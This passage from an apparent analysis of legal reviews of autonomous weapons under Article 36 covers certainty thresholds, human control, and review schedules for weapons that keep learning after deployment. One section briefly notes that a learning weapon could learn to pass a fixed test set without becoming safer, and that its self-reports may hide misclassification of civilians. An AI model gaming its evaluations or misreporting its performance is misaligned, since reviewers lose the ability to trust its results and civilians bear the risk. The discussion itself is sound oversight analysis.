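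Sari and Evans note that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The required level also depends on circumstances, because the law can require more certainty from a headquarters that picks the time and place of a strike than from a patrol that has walked into an ambush. A single certainty threshold in the software would not account for that difference.

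International Weapons Review, which advises on legal reviews of weapons, proposed in 2017 that a machine must at least match a trained human operator and should do better where possible. This standard is attractive because civilians would be no worse off than they are now. But human performance varies with fatigue, fear and the time available, so the reviewer has to specify the operator and the situation.

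A machine may also match people on average while making mistakes that no person would make. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that identifies enemy armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If buses are rare in the test set, the overall score will look excellent. A fair comparison with human operators would have to cover each kind of object separately, especially those carrying civilians.

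Sanders and Copeland accept that a state may require more than reasonable belief from a machine, as a matter of ethics and policy. One argument for this is that a machine need not fire to save its own life, so it can wait for better information. But a very high standard could exclude a system that is imperfect but safer than the soldiers it would replace. Whether this is a real drawback depends on what the state would use instead, which a review of one weapon may never cover.

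James Farrant and Christopher Ford proposed another approach in 2017, under which the acceptable reliability depends on how a failure would affect compliance with the rule in question. A navigation fault that sends a munition harmlessly into the sea would matter less than a fault that makes it mistake an ambulance for a truck. A calculation shows how consequences can set a threshold for striking. Let *p* be the probability that an object is military, *B* the value of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

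The law gives no such weights. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume civilian status in cases of doubt, however valuable the target might be, and any calculation must meet that minimum requirement. McFarland leaves the choice of standard to the reviewing state. The most defensible combination may be to require at least a trained operator's performance, and better performance as the consequences of an error become worse.

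### What people must be able to know and do

A state can sometimes make up for a machine's limits by keeping people involved. In a 2022 article, McFarland asks how much involvement IHL requires. He focuses on human intervention, his term for the direct operation of a weapon, such as assessing a target and pulling a trigger. He distinguishes this from the wider control that armed forces exercise through training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets.

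IHL does not specify how much human control is required, so McFarland infers it from the duties of the people involved. Responsible personnel must remain practically able to meet the obligations they normally bear in the operation. To do so, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. In some cases, very little control is enough. Armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer after launch, and leave lawful mines unsupervised for long periods.

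For a reviewer, this turns a vague demand for human control into questions about each legal duty. One such duty is to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Trumbull describes an AWS that searches 100 square miles for tanks for up to 24 hours and may find one in an open field or in a crowded street. If the commander has a live picture and can stop the strike, the review should test whether the picture arrives in time and whether a busy operator reacts to it. If the link may fail, the state needs to set tighter limits on area and duration before launch.

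McFarland treats these choices as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. He does not say how much risk is unacceptable, so a reviewer needs a standard of compliance from another source.

JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) places McFarland among the more permissive commentators, quoting his view that no rules of IHL appear to "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". That fits his view of autonomy in general, but his test could still rule out a particular system that keeps its commander ignorant or powerless. The ICRC holds that the rules on attack inherently require human control, and in 2019 it was still urging states to agree on the type and degree. McFarland derives his minimum for human control from the same rules but lets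 it vary with the operation.

Lawyers often argue about such points one at a time, a practice McFarland (2024) addresses in a later article in the *Journal of Military Studies*. In the abstract, McFarland proposes treating the introduction of autonomous capabilities as a constrained optimisation problem, a mathematical term for finding the best option that satisfies a set of limits. The aim is to find the best balance between the fundamental principles of IHL within normative, technological, strategic and operational limits.

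Under the framework, a reviewer of the tank-hunting AWS might list the things the state can vary, such as search area, duration, warhead and radio link. The reviewer would exclude any combination that breaks a legal rule, however useful it would be, and any that the technology cannot deliver or that would defeat the mission's purpose. A smaller search area lowers the risk to civilians but may not include the tanks, while a radio link allows intervention but gives the enemy something to jam. Considering these effects together could keep the reviewer from creating one legal problem while fixing another.

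The mathematics should not be treated as more precise than the law. Proportionality requires a judgement that weighs things with no common unit, so nobody can enter it as a simple numerical limit. The framework seems most useful for organising the evidence and identifying what is missing. It also allows that no combination may satisfy every limit, in which case the state should not field the system.

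### Can national reviews carry this load?

The campaign group Article 36 thinks that even good reviews are the wrong place to settle the future of AWS. In a 2016 briefing to delegates in Geneva, it pointed out that only states considering such weapons would review them. Those states need not publish the results, no international body checks compliance, and states with different legal traditions may reach different conclusions about the same system. The group also found a lack of evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. It fears that each narrow approval will become a precedent for the next, so that states gradually change the human role in war without deciding to.

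McFarland looks to cooperation between states to remedy weak national practice. He welcomes signs that states will share information on reviews and perhaps work towards common standards, which he hopes will improve compliance with Article 36 more generally. By 2020 Britain had convened a forum on weapons reviews, and Australia and Israel had described their procedures at the CCW. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* page lists reports from expert meetings held in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 on the review of AWS. Buchan also mentions a 2022 set of good practices from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

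Sharing can help a small state that lacks engineers, and common test methods would make it harder for a government to defend a careless review, but sharing does much less to address secrecy. The campaign group observed that states had mostly discussed their procedures and said little about the outcomes of reviews of systems with autonomous functions. Outsiders cannot tell from a published checklist whether a reviewer applied it honestly to a weapon that the defence ministry badly wanted. The group suggests borrowing from the regulation of medicines and pesticides, where independent bodies enforce compliance and new evidence of harm triggers another review. States could adopt part of that model without revealing military secrets, for example by giving a security-cleared inspector outside the ministry the power to see the test data.

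The group is also right that reviewers need a rule to apply. If states disagree about how much human control the law requires, two competent reviewers can examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Better testing cannot resolve that disagreement, but a treaty might. States would still need reviews to establish whether a given system falls within the treaty's terms, and those reviews would use much the same evidence about software, surroundings and human operators.

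## Reviewing weapons that go on learning after deployment

Weapons reviewers usually assume that a weapon will behave in the field as it did in testing, but a weapon whose software keeps learning after deployment may not. In *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), McFarland and Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, ask how a state can meet its Article 36 duty with such a weapon.

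Machine learning adjusts software by exposing it to data. A weapon's developers would collect examples of what it is likely to meet, and an algorithm would tune the weapon's responses to them. If the learning stops before deployment, engineers call it offline learning. The weapon can still react badly to something missing from the examples, but its way of responding does not change between missions. In situ learning, also called online learning, continues after deployment, so the weapon's behaviour on later missions depends partly on what happened on earlier ones.

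*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua 2020) describes one such technique, reinforcement learning. The software tries different actions in its working environment and uses the results to adjust itself, so training and use become one process. Armed forces might want this because the weapon could adapt to surroundings its designers knew little about.

### A single review before deployment

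On a plain reading of Article 36, the reviewer has to finish before the weapon enters service. McFarland and Assaad argue that for a weapon that learns after deployment, the reviewer would have to examine the learning algorithm and everything it might produce. The reviewer would have to anticipate each stimulus that could change the weapon's behaviour, predict the change, and decide whether the new behaviour would be lawful.

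The number of cases to test grows quickly when a weapon keeps learning. If a weapon can meet ten kinds of event, testers of a fixed system need to check ten responses. A learning system's response can also depend on earlier events and their order, and after twelve events, some of them chosen by the enemy, there are 10¹² possible histories. Many of those histories will leave the weapon behaving in much the same way, but testers cannot tell which ones without a good understanding of the algorithm.

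McFarland and Assaad conclude that a single review may be technically infeasible unless the designers constrain the learning very tightly. They also doubt that reviewers could confidently estimate how likely a weapon is to stay within the law over the long term.

### Repeated reviews in the field

The most popular remedy is to review the weapon in its initial state before deployment, and again at intervals afterwards. Vestner and Rossi proposed a version of this in 2021. The state would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios and accept that others might arise. Developers would then monitor the weapon's performance and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate the weapon.

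Existing practice gives this idea some legal support. The ICRC applies Article 36 to an existing weapon when a modification alters its function, and British policy calls for a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. These policies were presumably written for changes made by people, but McFarland and Assaad see no difficulty in extending them to changes the software makes itself. They add that later reviews would help a state meet its separate duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

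Learning after deployment creates a legal difficulty because Article 36 is meant to prevent harm, and a review can do that only if it comes before the behaviour it examines. If a weapon acquires an unlawful behaviour on its third day in the field and reviewers examine it on the thirtieth, soldiers have used the weapon for 27 days without the review the treaty required. The late review may still stop further harm.

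States and scholars also disagree about how often a weapon must be reviewed. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, which would not include making a drone lighter to save fuel. He rejects the idea that states must review AI weapons continuously throughout their lives. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons to their time in service. For a learning weapon, these positions differ fairly little in practice, because even on Buchan's view somebody has to watch the weapon closely enough to notice a material change.

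### What each review must cover

McFarland and Assaad accept that repeated reviews together satisfy Article 36, provided that each review, including the first, covers the weapon's present behaviour and any behaviour it might reasonably adopt before the next review. At each review, the reviewers must also be sufficiently certain that the weapon will not go beyond that range in the meantime.

The paper states the condition only in words, but it can also be written in symbols. Let *B* be the weapon's present behaviours, *R* the behaviours it could reach before the next review, and *L* the set of lawful behaviours. Reviewers must have sufficient confidence that *B* ∪ *R* ⊆ *L*. Inspecting only the weapon's present behaviours shows only that *B* lies within *L*. Assessing *R* as well keeps the review preventive.

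The size of *R* depends on how much the weapon can learn and how long it operates between reviews. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a weapon initially holds its fire if a civilian is within 200 metres of the target. Reviewers find that, with its warhead and in its intended area, it could lawfully fire with civilians as close as 150 metres. If learning can shorten the distance by at most 5 metres a day, *R* stays within *L* for ten days, and the reviewers have to return by then. If they can return only every 25 days, the engineers have to cap the change at 2 metres a day. The engineers could also set a floor of 150 metres that learning cannot alter, and then the review schedule would not matter for this behaviour.

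Nobody could calculate *R* this simply for a real weapon, which has many adjustable behaviours, and the law sets no fixed distance. But the example shows why McFarland and Assaad want the extent of a weapon's learning to determine its review schedule. They cite a 2018 report from the US defence secretary's office that recommended building limits into the running software so that it can adopt only allowable, predictable and recoverable behaviours. Another safeguard they cite would make the weapon stop and prompt its operator for input if it fails to perform as intended.

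### Must the behaviour be predictable?

Reviewers can meet the condition without predicting exactly what a weapon will do. Hua discusses AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its designers could not foresee its moves, but every move was legal because they had built in the rules of Go. A weapon's designers can similarly build in a boundary on a map or a maximum number of shots. The rule against attacking civilians is much harder to build in, because the software first has to recognise a civilian, and learning may change how it does so.

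Hua builds on a test from the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which armed forces may use a learning weapon without a person approving each attack if they can reasonably predict that it will comply with IHL. Hua would go further and require an optimal level of predictability, since engineers may one day be able to program such weapons to minimise civilian harm. On this view, requiring human approval for every attack could deprive armed forces of a way to reduce civilian casualties.

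Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider weapons that learn in real time likely to be illegal and worth banning in advance. They cite McFarland and Assaad, among others, for the view that such weapons almost certainly cannot go through the testing they would need. They argue that deploying a weapon that can change its own internal states and programming would breach Article 36, because the state could not ensure that the weapon's use would be lawful, and Article 51(4), because nobody could reliably direct the weapon or limit its effects.

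The 2023 paper is less strict, since it leaves room for learning within reviewed limits. The argument from Article 51(4) is strong against a weapon that can rewrite its own description of a target, but weak against one that only adjusts its aim within fixed bounds, because its users can still direct it and limit its effects. How far the argument applies therefore depends largely on whether engineers can keep the learning within those bounds, and neither paper reports an experiment on that.

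### Optimisation and modification

McFarland and Assaad also need a way to decide when learning requires an extra review. They distinguish optimisation, in which a system pursues a fixed goal more efficiently, from modification, in which its behaviour changes more extensively. Their example is an autonomous weapon system that locates and shoots targets. It learns from experience to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, adjusting for the target's distance and speed. They count this as optimisation because the system still locates and shoots targets.

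Learning can still endanger civilians when the system's goal is fixed. The same system might destroy more targets if it learned to fire with civilians closer by. McFarland and Assaad therefore add a legal constraint, under which an improvement can go without a new review only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. If the system learns to fire closer to civilians than the first review considered, it needs another review, even if its hit rate has improved. The state must reassess whether it is taking all feasible precautions in its choice of means and methods of attack, as Article 57 requires. Learning that creates a new type of risk to civilians also requires another review.

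Boothby drew a similar line in 2018. He found it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but unacceptable for it to loosen limits that reflect targeting law. He wanted testing to settle the cases in between.

A weapon that learns to aim ahead of a moving truck will miss in different places, because its shot will land on the road in front if the driver brakes. That hardly matters on an empty road, but near a busy crossing it could endanger people whom the old way of aiming would have spared. Software that trains on new examples can also lose some of its skill with old ones, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. After a month over the desert, a drone might recognise tanks better and ambulances worse. Its average score would improve, but a lawyer would want a new review before it flew over a town.

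### Measuring legal risk in the field

The legal constraint works only if somebody can tell when the risk has increased. A learning weapon needs a signal of success, and recording that a shot hit something is easier than recording that it hit the wrong thing. If the weapon mistakes a school bus for a military truck and destroys it, it may record a success, and further learning could make the mistake more likely. Correcting the error requires outside information, such as a human assessment of the strike, which may arrive weeks later or never.

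McFarland and Assaad point to research on systems that would report their own learning, so that users know when they may need a new legal review. They expect this to be only part of a solution. Self-reporting should work best for quantities a machine can measure directly, such as the size of the area it searches. It is less reliable for showing how well a system identifies civilians, because a system that has begun to misclassify civilians as soldiers will also report them as soldiers.

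Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that ties each AI system, including any autonomous weapon, to a responsible legal person. Legal terms attached to the system in code would govern what it may do while it runs. Such terms suit limits a machine can measure, but a rule about civilians would still depend on the weapon recognising them correctly. An armed force might test whether learning has damaged that ability by running the changed software on a fixed set of recorded scenes, many with civilians, and stop using the weapon if its results get worse. The scenes would have to stay out of the weapon's training data, or it could learn to pass the test without becoming safer elsewhere.

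McFarland and Assaad ask whether reviewers can count on timely access to weapons during combat, and whether armed forces can supply enough experts in the field to run the tests. They leave both questions open.

### When the surroundings, the law or the use changes

A weapon can also stop meeting the condition without learning anything. Behaviour that is lawful in an evacuated village may become unlawful once families return, so *L* shrinks while *B* stays the same. The condition therefore has to hold in every setting where commanders may use the weapon before the next review. McFarland and Assaad tie the reviewer's forecast to the weapon's intended circumstances of use. This deals with the problem as long as the state describes those circumstances honestly and its forces keep to them.

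Buchan argues that a state must also conduct a new review when its international obligations change. A future treaty on AWS could therefore require states that join it to re-review weapons already in service, even if their software has not changed.

People may also find new uses for a system. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, give the example of Project Maven, an American system that began as a tool for analysing video until its operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. Maven supports human decisions rather than attacking by itself, but operators could also find new uses for an AWS that a state had approved for one task. Assaad and Dorsey say such a shift may take a system outside its original review and require a new one. They also state more firmly than the 2023 paper that a single review before deployment is no longer enough for models that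 change afterwards.

### A fleet of different weapons

If each of 1,000 identical drones learns from its own experience, they will all become slightly different weapons. McFarland and Assaad ask how anyone could thoroughly review each of them, and they have no complete answer.

Reviewing only a sample of the drones could easily miss one that has moved outside *L*. Suppose each of 1,000 drones learns independently and has a 0.1% chance of moving outside *L* between reviews. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If exactly one has, a random sample of 50 will miss it 95% of the time.

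A state could avoid this by pooling what the drones learn. The drones would record their experience, and a central team would use that data to train one new version of the software, review it and install it on every drone. Reviewers would have one weapon to examine instead of 1,000. But the drones would no longer learn in the field. They would adapt only as fast as the central team could work, and any fault the reviewers missed would spread to the whole fleet. The delay seems worth accepting for software that decides what to attack. Each drone could still adjust its own aim within fixed limits.

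### Tyres on tanks

Pooled updates raise a timing problem that armies already face with ordinary software. In the Lieber Institute's article on reviews at the tactical edge, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military objectives. Engineers can update the software, but the army may need the new version within hours rather than weeks.

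It is unclear whether the update needs a new legal review. Under US Army policy, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again. After the tyre update, the weapon is still intended to destroy tanks, but its effects could change, because software that has learned to recognise tanks with tyres on them might also mistake a civilian lorry loaded with tyres for a tank. Under McFarland and Assaad's test, the reviewer would consider that possibility. McKee and Colclough do not say when retraining needs a new review, and they suggest that the Army define this.

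They regard the central office as a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. One proposal is for legal advisers in individual units to conduct preliminary reviews. Another is for headquarters to approve a base system and for lawyers at theatre level to review later modifications. They also suggest a fast-track review board that uses AI to help screen and prioritise cases.

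Approving a base system comes closest to meeting McFarland and Assaad's condition, because the first review could define in advance which updates people in the theatre may approve. Buchan doubts whether local reviewers at the front can judge complicated AI, and he adds that they may not know every branch of international law that binds their state.

Updates made by people have one advantage over in situ learning, because a commander can hold them back until a tester and a lawyer have checked them. The delay may leave soldiers with a weapon that misses disguised tanks, and people could die as a result, but the software in use has passed its review. A weapon that learns in situ changes without anyone releasing the change, so a delay in the review leaves unreviewed software in use.

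Frequent updates are likely to become normal in any case. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Articles of War, 2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja compare acquiring some military AI to buying a service rather than a product, because the software needs changes over time to stay safe and effective. A procurement process with a single legal review at a fixed point is poorly suited to such software.

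### What states have provisionally accepted

The CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has addressed both kinds of change. Its *Rolling text* (2025) records the wording the group had provisionally agreed on by December 2025. The UN's disarmament office lists a further version from June 2026 (UNODA, 2026), and the transcript of a later meeting records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026).

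The December draft says that states "should" review modifications with a significant impact on how an AWS identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This is close to McFarland and Assaad's view of when a new review is necessary. The draft presents the measure as something states should do in addition to their legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that phrase and make the measures legal requirements.

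Under a separate provision, states should ensure that an AWS cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Where it applies, this is stricter than McFarland and Assaad's proposal, because it would block the change until a person intervenes, whereas their proposal would schedule a review around the change. What the provision covers depends on what counts as a mission parameter. Learning to aim ahead of a moving target would probably remain permissible. Learning to fire closer to civilians might also fall outside the provision if nobody had made the minimum distance a mission parameter, so a state that wants the provision to work should specify that distance before launch.
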